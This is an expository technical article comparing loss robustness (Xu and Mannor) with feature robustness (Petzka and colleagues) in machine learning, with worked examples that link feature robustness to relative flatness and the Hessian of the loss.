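# Feature robustness and loss robustness: two definitions of how a model withstands changed inputs

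## Inputs, features, weights and loss

A trained machine learning model is robust if small changes to its input change its error only a little. Robustness matters for generalisation, which is how well a model performs on data it did not see in training. For example, if a new photograph closely resembles a training photograph and the model's error is nearly the same on both, then a low error on the training photograph means a low error on the new one. A precise definition of robustness must specify what counts as a small change and where to apply it, and researchers have made different choices.

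Xu and Mannor (2010) define loss robustness, also called algorithmic robustness, in *Robustness and Generalization*. They divide the space of possible data into cells before looking at any training data, then require a training point and any other point in the same cell to have nearly equal losses. The loss is a number that scores how wrong one prediction is. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2021) introduced feature robustness in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*. They perturb the values inside one layer of a neural network and measure how much the average loss on the training set changes.

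Both definitions measure a change in loss, but loss robustness applies the perturbation to the data point, while feature robustness applies it to an internal layer. The names can be confusing because "loss" refers to the quantity being measured and "feature" to the quantity being perturbed, so feature robustness is easily mistaken for a measure of how stable the features are.

### Loss, risk and the generalisation gap

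A supervised model f maps an input x, such as an image, to a prediction f(x), and a loss function ℓ compares that prediction with the correct label y. For squared error, the loss is (f(x) − y)². Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3.

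The quantity of real interest is the expected risk, the average loss over all the data the model might meet:

R(f) = average of ℓ(f(x), y) over pairs (x, y) from the data distribution D

Nobody can compute R(f), because nobody knows D. What one can compute is the empirical risk, the average loss on a training set S of n examples:

R(f, S) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The generalisation gap is R(f) − R(f, S). It tends to be positive because training selects weights that make the loss small on the n training examples. Xu and Mannor describe the training error as an optimistically biased estimate of the risk, especially for small samples.

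A separate test set gives a direct estimate of R(f). A generalisation bound does a different job, which is to limit the gap using only the training set and some property of the model or of the training algorithm. It has the form

with probability at least 1 − η, R(f) − R(f, S) ≤ B

The probability is over the draw of the training set. If one collected new training data and retrained the model many times, the inequality would fail in at most a fraction η of the repetitions. The guarantee applies to the average over new inputs, not to any single input.

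In the simplest case, the model is fixed before the sample is drawn, and the loss always lies between 0 and a ceiling M. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded quantities, then gives B = M · √(ln(1/η) / (2n)). With M = 1, η = 0.05 and n = 10,000, B is about 0.012. A trained model doesn't meet the first condition, because its weights depend on the same sample used to measure its loss. Most of the theory of generalisation deals with this dependence. Xu and Mannor name two established approaches. Uniform convergence covers every model in a class at once, but adds a term that grows with the richness of the class. Stability arguments are based on how much the learned model changes when one example is removed from the training set. Xu and Mannor offer robustness as an alternative to both, which leaves the training set unchanged and considers how the finished model performs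 on points close to the training points.

If B is larger than M, the inequality holds for every model and so gives no information about any particular one. Petzka and colleagues consider the traditional measures, which rest on the empirical risk and the complexity of the model class, uninformative for models flexible enough to fit even randomly assigned labels, as large neural networks often are. Xu and Mannor's assumption that the loss never exceeds M also rules out ordinary cross-entropy, which grows without limit as the probability of the correct class approaches zero. To apply their theorem to cross-entropy, one has to cap the loss or limit the inputs and weights.

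### Three places to perturb a network

A neural network computes its output in layers, and one can cut it at any of them. Petzka and colleagues write the result as

f(x) = g(wφ(x))

Here φ is the feature extractor, which consists of all the layers up to the cut. Its output φ(x) is a list of m numbers, the feature values, and m is the feature dimension. The matrix w holds the weights of the next layer, with one column for each feature and one row for each neuron in that layer. The function g is everything after the multiplication by w. Together, w and g form the head, which acts on φ(x).

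One of the networks in Petzka and colleagues' experiments takes 784 input values and passes them through layers of 512, 128, 16 and 8 neurons to an output layer of 2. With the cut just before the output layer, m is 8 and w is a 2 × 8 matrix. With the cut after the layer of 128 neurons, m is 128 and w is a 16 × 128 matrix. If the cut comes before the first layer, φ leaves x unchanged and the features are the 784 input values. The same network therefore has several feature spaces, and a statement about feature robustness is always relative to a chosen cut. A feature can also be a direction in the space of activations that combines several neurons. Here Petzka and colleagues follow earlier work by Christian Szegedy and others, who found such directions just as interpretable as individual neurons.

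The split is useful because it shifts the study of generalisation from the raw inputs to the head. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) applies the same split to convolutional image networks and links generalisation to the head's robustness in feature space. This link depends on the assumption that labels are locally constant, meaning that small changes in the features do not change the correct label.

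With the split in place, a perturbation can enter at three points:

- **The input.** Replace x by x + ξ. The change passes through φ before it reaches the head, and φ may shrink it or magnify it.
- **The features.** Replace φ(x) by φ(x) + z. The change skips φ altogether, and there may be no input x′ that would have produced those feature values.
- **The weights.** Replace w by w + v. The data stay the same, and a single change v applies to every example at once.

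The last two have a close connection, which Petzka and colleagues call their key identity. Suppose the feature perturbation has the form z = Aφ(x) for some m × m matrix A. Then

g(w(φ(x) + Aφ(x))) = g((w + wA)φ(x))

The left side is the original head applied to perturbed features, and the right side is a head with perturbed weights applied to the original features. One line of matrix algebra proves they are equal. For example, if the features are φ(x) = (3, 4) and the weights are a single row w = (2, −1), then wφ(x) = 2. If A raises the first feature by 10%, the features become (3.3, 4) and the product becomes 2.6. Raising the first weight by 10% instead, to 2.2, gives the same product, 2.2 · 3 − 4 = 2.6.

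The identity equates outputs, but it equates losses only if the correct label is the same before and after the perturbation, which is why the labels need to be locally constant. It applies to perturbations of the input only when the network is cut before the first layer, where the inputs and features are the same.

### The loss landscape

For a fixed training set, the empirical risk is a function of the weights alone, and its graph is the loss landscape. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this risk and, if it succeeds, ends near a minimum. A minimum is flat if the weights can move some distance with little effect on the loss, and sharp if a small move raises the loss a lot.

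A model with one weight shows how to measure this. Let the model predict wx, let the loss be squared error, and let the training set consist of a single point with x = 3 and y = 1.5. The loss is

(3w − 1.5)² = 9(w − 0.5)²

with its minimum at w = 0.5 and a second derivative of 18. Now take a different training point, x = 0.3 and y = 0.15. The minimum is again at w = 0.5 with a loss of zero, but the second derivative is only 0.18. Moving the weight from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the loss by 0.09 in the first case and by 0.0009 in the second. The first minimum is a hundred times as sharp.

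The second derivative of the same loss with respect to the input x is 2w², which is 0.5 for both training points. Shifting either input by 0.1 with the label held fixed raises the loss by 0.0025, even though the two minima have very different curvature with respect to the weights. Curvature in the weights and curvature in the input are separate quantities, and authors mostly use "sharpness" for the first.

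Changing the weight and changing the input have the same effect when each change is measured relative to the original value. At the first training point, raising the weight by 10% moves the prediction from 1.5 to 1.65 and the loss from 0 to 0.0225. Raising the input by 10% instead gives the same results. This is the key identity with a single weight and a single feature.

With p weights, the second derivatives form a p × p matrix, the Hessian H. Its entry in row i and column j is the second derivative of the empirical risk with respect to weights i and j. For a small change v of the weights,

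R(w + v) ≈ R(w) + (gradient · v) + ½ vᵀHv

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the quadratic term is the largest one left. Near a stationary solution, curvature controls the leading response to small changes in the weights (Opazo 2026, *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*).

The classical way to reduce H to one number is to take its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues. If v has length r and points in a uniformly random direction, the quadratic term is on average r² · tr(H) / (2p). This average can hide a direction of high curvature. For example, if p = 1,000 and H has one eigenvalue of 18 and the rest are zero, the quadratic term averages 0.00009 for a random step of length 0.1, but is 0.09 for a step of the same length along the eigenvector with eigenvalue 18.

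The statement that "the gradient is zero" needs a second qualification, because it applies to the average loss, and individual training points can still have nonzero gradients that cancel. Opazo gives an example with three points that have the same input, two with label 1 and one with label 0. The best possible model gives label 1 a probability of 2/3. Each point with label 1 pulls that probability up, and the point with label 0 pulls it down twice as hard as either of them, so the gradients sum to zero although none of the three points is at its own minimum. This doesn't affect statements about the average loss, but it matters for statements about a particular training point, where the first-order term is still present and, for small enough perturbations, outweighs the curvature term.

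Interest in flat minima goes back at least to work by Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber in the 1990s, and Petzka and colleagues cite a large empirical comparison in which flatness measures correlated with generalisation better than the alternatives did. Laurent Dinh and others raised a well-known objection. For example, a network with two weights in sequence that computes v · max(0, ux) can fit the single point x = 1, y = 1 perfectly with u = v = 1 or with u = 0.1 and v = 10. Both pairs of weights define the same function, but with squared error the trace of the Hessian is 4 for the first pair and about 200 for the second. Because the trace can change fiftyfold while the function stays the same, it can't by itself explain how the function behaves on new data. Petzka and colleagues respond with relative flatness, which scales the curvature of one layer by the size of its weights.

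It is still unclear how much flatness helps generalisation. Petzka and colleagues point to training methods that seek low loss at perturbed weights and generalise better as a result. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) describes relative flatness as potentially necessary for generalisation and reports that steering training away from flat minima reliably delays generalisation. It also cites earlier evidence that encouraging flatter minima brings no substantial improvement. These results need not conflict, because the methods reward different kinds of flatness, but they are evidence against the view that flatter is always better.

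### The dispute

Loss robustness is older and more widely used than feature robustness. *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (2022) lists applications from support vector machines to matrix completion and deep networks.

Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) argue that loss robustness is also the better definition. Their argument appears in an appendix to *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, a conference paper about test data that follow a different distribution from the training data. They object that feature robustness "trivially depends on the sharpness", because expanding the perturbed loss to second order immediately gives the Hessian in the weights. In their view, the definition therefore provides less information about the loss landscape. They also consider "feature" vague and hard to define in general, and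 expect a robustness defined through the loss to be easier to analyse with the standard tools for generalisation bounds. They say that loss robustness is easy to obtain because it does not require finding orthogonal matrices first (the rotations and reflections of feature space over which Petzka and colleagues average), and they stress that it depends on where the data lie. Petzka and colleagues had already objected that Xu and Mannor's notion requires choosing cells before seeing a sample, which can make robustness hard to estimate for a model that depends on that sample. They argue that flatness is a local property around the training points, so a notion of robustness connected to it must also be local to those points.

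## The two definitions side by side

The objections on both sides depend on which points count as close to a training point and how to add up the changes in loss at those points, both of which the full definitions specify.

### Loss robustness

Let Z be the set of all possible examples z = (x, y), let S be a training set of n examples from Z, and let f_S be the model that a learning algorithm produces from S. Xu and Mannor call the algorithm (K, ε(S))-robust if one can divide Z into K disjoint cells C₁, …, C_K such that, for every training example s and every z in Z,

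if s and z lie in the same cell, then |ℓ(f_S, s) − ℓ(f_S, z)| ≤ ε(S)

Here ℓ(f_S, z) is the loss of f_S on the example z, and K is the number of cells. The number ε(S) limits how much the loss can differ between a training example and any other point in its cell. It may depend on S, because a different training set produces a different model, but K and the cells cannot.

The condition applies to every z in the cell, however unlikely z is to occur. It does not constrain the loss in cells that contain no training example.

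The usual way to build cells is to cover Z with K numbered balls of radius γ/2 and assign each point to the first ball that contains it. Two points in the same cell are then at most γ apart, so if the loss changes by at most ε(S) within distance γ of every training example, the algorithm is (K, ε(S))-robust. The converse does not hold, because the definition does not limit the difference in loss between two points in different cells, even if they are very close together.

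Cells contain labels as well as inputs. Suppose a classifier with labels +1 and −1 has loss 0 when it is right and 1 when it is wrong. If a cell held both a training example (x, +1) and the pair (x, −1), the classifier would be right on one and wrong on the other, so ε(S) would have to be 1. Xu and Mannor avoid this by splitting each cell by label. Their first example is a classifier with margin γ, meaning its decision does not change within distance γ of any training input. They cover the input space with N balls of radius γ/2, split each resulting cell in two by label, and get K = 2N cells with ε(S) = 0.

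When labels are numbers, a cell combines a small region of inputs with a short interval of labels. Xu and Mannor give a bound for linear regression, with absolute error as the loss and a weight vector of length at most c. If inputs within a cell differ by at most r, and labels by at most r, the loss varies by at most (c + 1)r, where cr comes from the inputs and r from the labels.

A value of ε(S) = 0 doesn't imply that a model is accurate. Another of Xu and Mannor's examples is a rule that divides the input space into K regions and predicts the most common training label in each region. The prediction is constant within a region, so the loss for a given label is constant there too, and the rule is (2K, 0)-robust. It would still be (2K, 0)-robust if the labels were assigned by coin toss and so were impossible to predict.

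The definition is also strict, because a single training example near the decision boundary can stop a classifier from meeting it. Xu and Mannor add a weaker version, pseudo-robustness, which requires the condition to hold for only n̂ of the n training examples. If 9,900 of 10,000 training inputs lie more than γ from the decision boundary, the classifier is pseudo-robust with ε(S) = 0 and n̂ = 9,900. The other 100 examples count toward the generalisation bound at the maximum possible loss difference, which adds 1% of the loss ceiling M.

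Zou and colleagues go in the other direction. They quote Xu and Mannor's definition, but for their own theorem they use the largest loss difference between any two points of the same cell, whether or not either is a training example:

ε = max over cells Cᵢ of sup |ℓ(z) − ℓ(z′)|, with z and z′ in Cᵢ

In a cell that contains a training example, the change is small because the losses at z and z′ are each within ε(S) of the training example's loss, and so within 2ε(S) of each other. The definitions differ most in empty cells, where Xu and Mannor require nothing and Zou and colleagues require the loss to be nearly constant. When there are many more cells than training examples, most cells are empty.

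### Feature robustness

With the network written as f(x) = g(wφ(x)) as before, let A be an m × m matrix that never lengthens a vector (its operator norm is at most 1). Petzka and colleagues define the perturbed features as

φ_A(x) = (I + A)φ(x) = φ(x) + Aφ(x)

where I is the identity matrix. Replacing A by αA, with α a small positive number, makes the perturbation smaller without changing its direction. The resulting change in the average loss on the training set is

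E(αA) = (1/n) · Σ [ ℓ(g(wφ_αA(xᵢ)), y(φ_αA(xᵢ))) − ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) ]

and the model is ((δ, S, A), ε)-feature robust if |E(αA)| ≤ ε for every α between 0 and δ. The triple (δ, S, A) records how large the perturbation may get, around which examples, and in which direction.

The term y(φ_αA(xᵢ)) is the correct label of the perturbed features, even if no input has those features. Petzka and colleagues make it meaningful by assuming that each input has exactly one correct label and that inputs with the same features have the same label, so the label is a function on feature space. One still can't look up this label in practice, but assuming that labels are locally constant allows yᵢ to replace it. They consider this assumption reasonable for classification, but unrealistic or at least restrictive for regression.

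The matrix A determines what is perturbed. If its only nonzero entry is a 1 in the j-th place on the diagonal, feature j changes by up to a fraction δ of its value and the other features don't change. With δ = 0.1, an activation of 5 changes by at most 0.5 and an activation of 0.02 by at most 0.002. If v is a unit vector in feature space, the matrix vvᵀ perturbs the features along v in proportion to their component in that direction.

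The perturbation is made proportional to the features for two reasons. The key identity needs a perturbation of the form Aφ(x), and Petzka and colleagues argue that such a perturbation alters only the features that matter for a given example, leaving alone those the example does not express. Their argument holds for matrices that pick out a neuron or a direction, but not for rotations. A quarter turn sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), so with δ = 0.1 it adds 0.1 to a feature whose value was zero. Since most of the paper's results use rotations, the second reason is weaker than the first. With rotations, the perturbation is proportional to the features only in that its length is at most δ times the length of φ(x). Examples with long feature vectors move further, and an example whose features are all zero never moves.

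In the averaged version, one draws A at random from some distribution and averages E(αA) over the draws before taking the absolute value. Petzka and colleagues mainly use orthogonal matrices, all equally likely. Such a matrix sends φ(x) to a uniformly random vector of the same length, so the perturbed features are uniformly distributed on a small sphere around φ(x). Randomising the radius as well can produce any rotationally symmetric cloud inside a ball around φ(x), for example a normal distribution cut off at the ball's edge. Averaged feature robustness thus concerns small round clouds around the training examples, and their roundness later ties it to the trace of the Hessian.

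| | Loss robustness | Feature robustness |
|---|---|---|
| What moves | The whole example, input and label | The feature values at one layer |
| Neighbourhood | The cell around the training example, of any shape; one chooses it before seeing data | A ball around φ(x) with radius δ times the length of φ(x) |
| Joint or separate movement | Each training example separately | One matrix moves all training examples together |
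| Worst case or average | Worst case over the cell and over the training examples | Signed mean over the training examples, and over matrices in the averaged version |
| Labels | Each z brings its own label, and cells separate different labels | The correct label of the perturbed features, which one usually has to assume is unchanged |
| Chosen layer | Irrelevant | Every layer gives its own value |

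### An example with two training points

Consider a model with two inputs that predicts 2x₁ + x₂, so w = (2, 1). We cut it before the first layer, so φ(x) = x and m = 2. The loss is squared error. The training set has two points, (1, 0) with label 2 and (0, 1) with label 1, and the model fits both exactly. We assume that the labels are constant within a disc of radius 0.1 around each point.

If one moves the first point by z = (z₁, z₂), the prediction changes by 2z₁ + z₂ and the loss rises from 0 to (2z₁ + z₂)². For a step of length 0.1 at an angle θ to the direction of w, this equals

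0.1² · (2² + 1²) · cos²θ = 0.05 · cos²θ

The average of cos²θ over all directions is ½, so the average loss after a random step of length 0.1 is 0.025, and it is the same for the second point. The model is therefore feature robust on average over orthogonal matrices with δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.025. The largest loss in either disc is 0.05, when the step points along w or directly against it.

The factor of 2 between these numbers is the feature dimension m. The squares of a unit vector's m coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/m over the sphere, and so does cos²θ. With m = 512, a single row of weights of the same length and feature vectors of length 1, the worst loss is still 0.05, but the average falls to about 0.0001. The worst case is now 512 times the average because the loss is sensitive to only one direction. If w has ten rows, the loss can be sensitive to as many as ten directions,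 and for a model that fits its training data exactly, the factor at any one training point lies, to leading order, between 51 and 512. The average over rotations can therefore be very low for a wide layer even when the loss is much more sensitive to one direction.

Averaging over matrices does not cause the gap in this example, because every orthogonal matrix, taken alone, gives exactly 0.025. A rotation that moves the first point along w moves the second at right angles to w, where the loss does not change, so the mean of the two losses stays the same. No matrix of norm 1 gives a larger value, because a matrix that moved both points by their full length along w would have norm √2. If the training set contained only the first point, the largest value for a matrix of norm 1 would be 0.05. Petzka and colleagues have a version of their result that holds for every matrix of norm at most 1, but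 it still averages over the training examples, so it isn't a worst case over the points.

Loss robustness cannot use the two discs as cells, because their centres come from the training set. If the inputs lie in the square where both coordinates run from −1 to 1, a 29 × 29 grid divides it into small squares with diagonals just under 0.1. The small square containing a training input then lies inside that input's disc, and the loss there is at most 0.05 for examples with the same label as the training point. The cells must also divide the labels. If the labels run from −3 to 3 in intervals of length 0.1, there are 841 · 60 = 50,460 cells, and a cell now contains pairs whose label is up to 0.1 away from the training label. This raises the limit on the loss to (0.224 + 0.1)², or about 0.105. Shorter label intervals bring the limit back towards 0.05 but require more cells.

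The two definitions also depend differently on the true labels. If we replace the assumption of constant labels with a correct label of 2x₁ + x₂ everywhere, the model is perfect. Petzka and colleagues' definition evaluates the perturbed features against their own correct label, so the change in loss is 0 for every matrix. The 0.025 therefore came entirely from the assumption about labels. Loss robustness with the cells above does not improve to 0, because the definition includes pairs (x, y) in each cell that have a wrong label, even though these pairs never occur.

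Feature robustness depends on the choice of layer. If we insert a layer that doubles the second input, the features become (x₁, 2x₂) and the weights become (2, 0.5), but the model computes the same function as before. The training points now have features (1, 0) and (0, 2). Assuming the labels stay constant over the slightly larger region, the average loss after a random perturbation is 0.021 for the first point and 0.085 for the second, so ε rises from 0.025 to 0.053. Loss robustness doesn't change, because the loss on each input is the same as before.

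### Gains and losses can cancel

E(αA) is a signed mean, and the absolute value is taken only after the summation, so a rise in the loss of one training example can cancel a fall in the loss of another. For example, the model 2x₁ + x₂ with φ(x) = x no longer fits exactly if the labels are changed to 2.2 for (1, 0) and 0.85 for (0, 1). Suppose A is the identity matrix, which raises both features in proportion. At α = 0.1, the first prediction goes from 2 to 2.2 and its loss falls by 0.04, while the second goes from 1 to 1.1 and its loss rises by 0.04, so the mean change is zero. For α between 0 and 0.1, the mean change stays within 0.00625 of zero. The model is therefore feature robust for this matrix with ε = 0.00625, although each loss changes by up to 0.04, more than six times as much.

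Averaging over orthogonal matrices adds a second kind of cancellation, because for every orthogonal matrix O, the matrix −O is equally likely and pushes the features the opposite way. Any change in loss proportional to the size of the perturbation therefore cancels, leaving only the effect of curvature. Loss robustness takes the worst case instead, so it still depends on the slope of the loss at each training example. With the new labels, the averaged change is still exactly 0.025, the same as when the model fitted perfectly. But at (1, 0) the model already predicts 0.2 too little, and a step of length 0.1 against w lowers the prediction by another 0.224. This raises the loss from 0.04 to about 0.179, so the worst-case increase in the disc around (1, 0) is 0.139, up from 0.05 with the original label.

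An average that lets differences in loss cancel is of little use for a guarantee about individual inputs, but it is suitable for studying generalisation. The generalisation gap is itself a difference between two averages, so a new input with a lower loss than the nearest training example offsets one with a higher loss. Xu and Mannor also use averages to define "weak robustness", which compares the average loss on a fresh sample with the average loss on the training set. They prove that weak robustness is both necessary and sufficient for an algorithm to generalise in the limit of ever more data.

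### Other meanings of "feature"

Zou and colleagues are only partly right to call "feature" vague. In Petzka and colleagues' definition, the word is precise once a layer has been chosen. But "robust feature" is an established term for something else in other robustness research, and readers who know that work will easily misread "feature robustness".

The best-known use comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, a study of why tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image can make a classifier fail. For them a feature is any function h from inputs to real numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. The labels y are +1 or −1. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

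average of y · h(x) ≥ ρ

over the data distribution, which means that it correlates with the label. A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if the correlation survives the worst permitted change ξ of each input:

average of [ minimum over permitted ξ of y · h(x + ξ) ] ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature is one that correlates with the label but fails this condition even for γ = 0.

Suppose the first input coordinate always equals y, the second always equals 0.05y, and both labels are equally common. An adversary can change each coordinate by up to 0.1. The scaled features are h₁(x) = x₁ and h₂(x) = 20x₂. Both equal y on clean data, so both are useful with ρ = 1. The adversary can reduce y · h₁ only to 0.9, so h₁ is robust. Changing x₂ by 0.1 moves h₂ by 2, which can take y · h₂ from 1 to −1, so h₂ is non-robust. Training only for accuracy does not favor h₁, because both features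 predict y equally well on clean data.

Ilyas and colleagues' property belongs to a feature together with a data distribution. Petzka and colleagues' property, feature robustness, belongs to a trained model together with a training set, and only theirs includes a loss. Ilyas and colleagues perturb the input, while Petzka and colleagues perturb the feature values at a layer. For example, if a network is cut just after h₁ and h₂, one head can predict with h₁ alone and another with h₂ alone. Both fit perfectly, and with squared error, δ = 0.1 and locally constant labels, both have an averaged change in loss of 0.01. Feature robustness at this layer doesn't distinguish the two heads, because the perturbation is applied directly to the values of h₁ and h₂, after the step in which a small change in the input becomes a large change in h₂.

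In their experiments, Ilyas and colleagues take the features a deep network uses to be the activations of its penultimate layer, which is also the layer Petzka and colleagues mostly use for φ. They built a new training set from the image collection CIFAR-10 by starting from unrelated images and adjusting the pixels until these activations matched those of the original images. When the activations came from a network trained to resist attacks, ordinary training on the new images gave a classifier with good accuracy on both clean and attacked images. With activations from an ordinary network, the classifier was again accurate on clean images but had almost no resistance to attack. In a further experiment, they perturbed each image slightly so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to another class, then labelled it with that class. The labels looked wrong to a person, yet a classifier trained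 on these images did well on the original, correctly labelled test set. This is their main evidence that non-robust features carry real information about the label.

Ilyas and colleagues admit that their formal definition is looser than the idea behind it. The sum of a useful, robust feature and a useless, fragile one can count as useful and non-robust, even though only the robust part is useful. They argue that such sums cannot explain their experimental results, because the trained classifiers would then not have generalised. Others dispute how much the idea explains. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions the usefulness of noise-like features and argues that, if they were as useful as natural ones, a model should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that do not use such features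 and calls them "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular set of weights.

Later papers still use the terminology, with variations. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) applies the definition to activations in the penultimate layer, so its features are the same kind as Petzka and colleagues', but it still perturbs the input. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) defines features separately for each class. In that paper, a feature for class c is robust if it still correlates with c after an adversarial perturbation, and non-robust if it correlates with some other class instead.

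An earlier definition leaves labels out altogether. Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018), in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, look for functions of the input that move little when the input moves. With r for the size of the input change, t for the change in the function and p for a probability, a function h is robust if

Pr[ some x′ within distance r of x has |h(x) − h(x′)| ≥ t ] ≤ p

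for a random input x. (Garg and colleagues write ε for r and δ for t, so ε is the size of the perturbation there, where in Petzka and colleagues' definition it limits the change in loss.) A constant function would pass this test trivially, so they also require the feature to vary substantially across the data.

They work mostly with a second form, in which a function F assigns values to all n points of a dataset X at once. F is robust for X if moving every point by at most r changes the list of n values by at most t in Euclidean distance. Their method links any two data points closer than some threshold and takes the feature values from an eigenvector of the resulting graph. In the simplest case, the data form two equally large clusters, with points at most 4r apart within a cluster and at least 10r apart across clusters. With a threshold of 6r, moving every point by at most r neither breaks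 a link within a cluster nor creates one between clusters. The feature takes one value on the first cluster and another on the second, and no permitted perturbation changes these values, except possibly by flipping all their signs.

The two clusters need not correspond to two classes. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their features may contain no information about the labels, though a linear classifier on top of them gave competitive results in their experiments. Their condition concerns how the feature value changes with the input, whereas Petzka and colleagues consider how the loss changes with the feature value. Garg and colleagues note that robust features yield a robust model if the classifier on top of them does not magnify small changes too much.

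## Feature robustness as curvature in the weights

The key identity, g(w(φ(x) + Aφ(x))) = g((w + wA)φ(x)), converts a perturbation of the features into a perturbation of the weights, so feature robustness can be calculated from the loss landscape. Petzka, Adilova and colleagues (2020) used it in *Feature-Robustness, Flatness and Generalization Error for Deep Neural Networks* to derive a first link between robustness and flatness. A year later, Petzka and colleagues replaced the flatness measure with a more precise one, relative flatness, and stated the link as their Theorem 5.

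### From features to weights

Let R(w) be the empirical risk as a function of the weights w of the chosen layer, with the rest of the network fixed. If the labels do not change under the perturbation, one can apply the identity to every training example and average:

E(αA) = R(w + αwA) − R(w)

The left side is the change in average loss when the features move, and the right side is the difference in height between two points on the loss landscape. The equality holds exactly for perturbations of any size, but it covers only weight changes of the form wA. For example, if two neurons in the layer have identical weights, no perturbation of the features corresponds to a weight change that makes them differ.

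For small α, a second-order expansion gives

R(w + αwA) − R(w) = α · (gradient · wA) + ½α² · Σ (w_s A) H_{s,t} (w_t A)ᵀ + O(α³)

The sum runs over all pairs of rows s and t of w. The m × m block H_{s,t} of the Hessian holds the second derivatives of R with respect to one weight in row s and one in row t. O(α³) stands for terms that shrink at least as fast as α³. At a local minimum the gradient is zero, so the sum is the leading term. Zou and colleagues call the link trivial because this step is short.

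### Averaging over rotations

The sum still depends on A. Each of its terms is the trace of the product of H_{s,t} and the m × m matrix (w_t A)ᵀ(w_s A), so we can average the sum over all orthogonal A by averaging that matrix.

Flipping the sign of one column of A gives another orthogonal matrix that is just as likely, so every off-diagonal entry averages to zero. Swapping two columns also gives an equally likely matrix, so all m diagonal entries have the same average. The diagonal entries add up to the inner product ⟨w_s, w_t⟩, because orthogonal matrices preserve inner products. Each diagonal entry therefore averages ⟨w_s, w_t⟩/m, and each term in the sum averages ⟨w_s, w_t⟩ · tr(H_{s,t})/m.

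Petzka and colleagues define relative flatness as

κ = Σ ⟨w_s, w_t⟩ · tr(H_{s,t}), summed over all pairs of rows

Theorem 5 then says that, at a local minimum with locally constant labels, the model is feature robust on average over orthogonal matrices with

ε = δ²κ/(2m) + O(δ³)

Despite the name, a larger κ means a sharper minimum.

In the earlier example with two training points, w = (2, 1) has a single row, so κ is the squared length of w times the trace of H. The average loss is ½[(w₁ − 2)² + (w₂ − 1)²], and its Hessian H is the identity matrix, which has trace 2. The squared length of w is 5, so κ = 10. With δ = 0.1 and m = 2, the formula gives 0.01 · 10/4 = 0.025, the same as the direct calculation. The two agree exactly because the loss is quadratic in the weights.

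One can also write κ without any derivatives in the weights. For a single example, each block H_{s,t} is a number times φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ, and the trace of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ is ‖φ(x)‖². Collecting the terms gives

κ = average over the training set of ‖φ(xᵢ)‖² · tr(Hessian of the loss in the features at φ(xᵢ))

with the label held at yᵢ. In the example, both feature vectors have length 1 and both Hessians are 2wᵀw, with trace 10. So κ depends only on what φ and the head compute, and any change to the weights that leaves both functions the same also leaves κ the same.

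### Computing κ for a classifier

*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025), a comparison of sharpness measures, describes κ as computationally expensive because it needs traces of Hessian blocks. For the last layer of a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the blocks have a simple formula. Let p_k be the probability the model gives to class k and w_k the row of weights for that class. For one example, the closed form that Opazo gives is equivalent to

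κ = ‖φ(x)‖² · Σ p_k ‖w_k − w̄‖², where w̄ = Σ p_k w_k

The sum measures how far the rows spread around their probability-weighted mean. With the weights held fixed, it tends to zero as one probability approaches 1, so a confident classifier often has a small κ.

*An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* extends the block formula to networks that average their last convolutional layer over all image positions. In its timings with 30 inputs and 50 filters, the formula took 0.005 seconds and automatic differentiation took 0.56 seconds. But the paper's final measure keeps only the terms with s = t, so it differs from κ.

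The dropped terms can make a large difference. In the earlier three-point example from Opazo, the single feature is 1 and the class weights are 0 for label 0 and ln 2 for label 1. Both κ and the sum over s = t alone are 0.107. Adding 10 to both class weights changes none of the probabilities and leaves κ at 0.107, but it raises the sum over s = t to 47.6.

The same problem affects ‖w‖² · tr(H), an upper bound on κ used in Petzka and colleagues' 2020 version of the theorem. In this example, the bound rises from 0.21 to 95. Opazo finds that recent work still uses it in place of κ to certify robustness and to guide training. He proves that such shifts can make the bound arbitrarily large, and that subtracting the mean row from every row is the shift that minimizes it.

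### Where the assumptions enter

At a local minimum, the first-order term vanishes for each matrix A and the quadratic term is never negative, so the estimated change is largest at α = δ. The averaged theorem doesn't need a local minimum, because the first-order terms for A and −A cancel anywhere in the loss landscape. It only needs the absolute value of κ in place of κ, which may be negative. Dropping the assumption of a minimum helps with cross-entropy, which has no finite minimum when the model can separate the training data perfectly, because the loss keeps falling as the weights grow.

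Neither version controls the loss on a single data point. In Opazo's three-point example, lowering the feature from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss on each of the two points with label 1 by 0.0023 and lowers the loss on the point with label 0 by about twice as much. The average loss rises by only about 0.000005, as κ predicts.

Two derivatives are enough to define κ, but the expansion needs slightly more, such as bounded third derivatives, for its remainder to be of order δ³. Networks with rectified linear units (ReLU), which output max(0, z), are not differentiable where a unit switches on. Petzka and colleagues note that the formulas still hold almost everywhere in weight space. The formulas therefore apply at a typical point, but only for perturbations too small to switch a unit on or off.

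The first step requires locally constant labels because it replaces the correct label of the perturbed features with yᵢ. Petzka and colleagues also prove a version for approximately constant labels, which requires that this replacement changes the loss, on average over the training examples, by at most Cδ³ for some constant C. The error then becomes part of the remainder.

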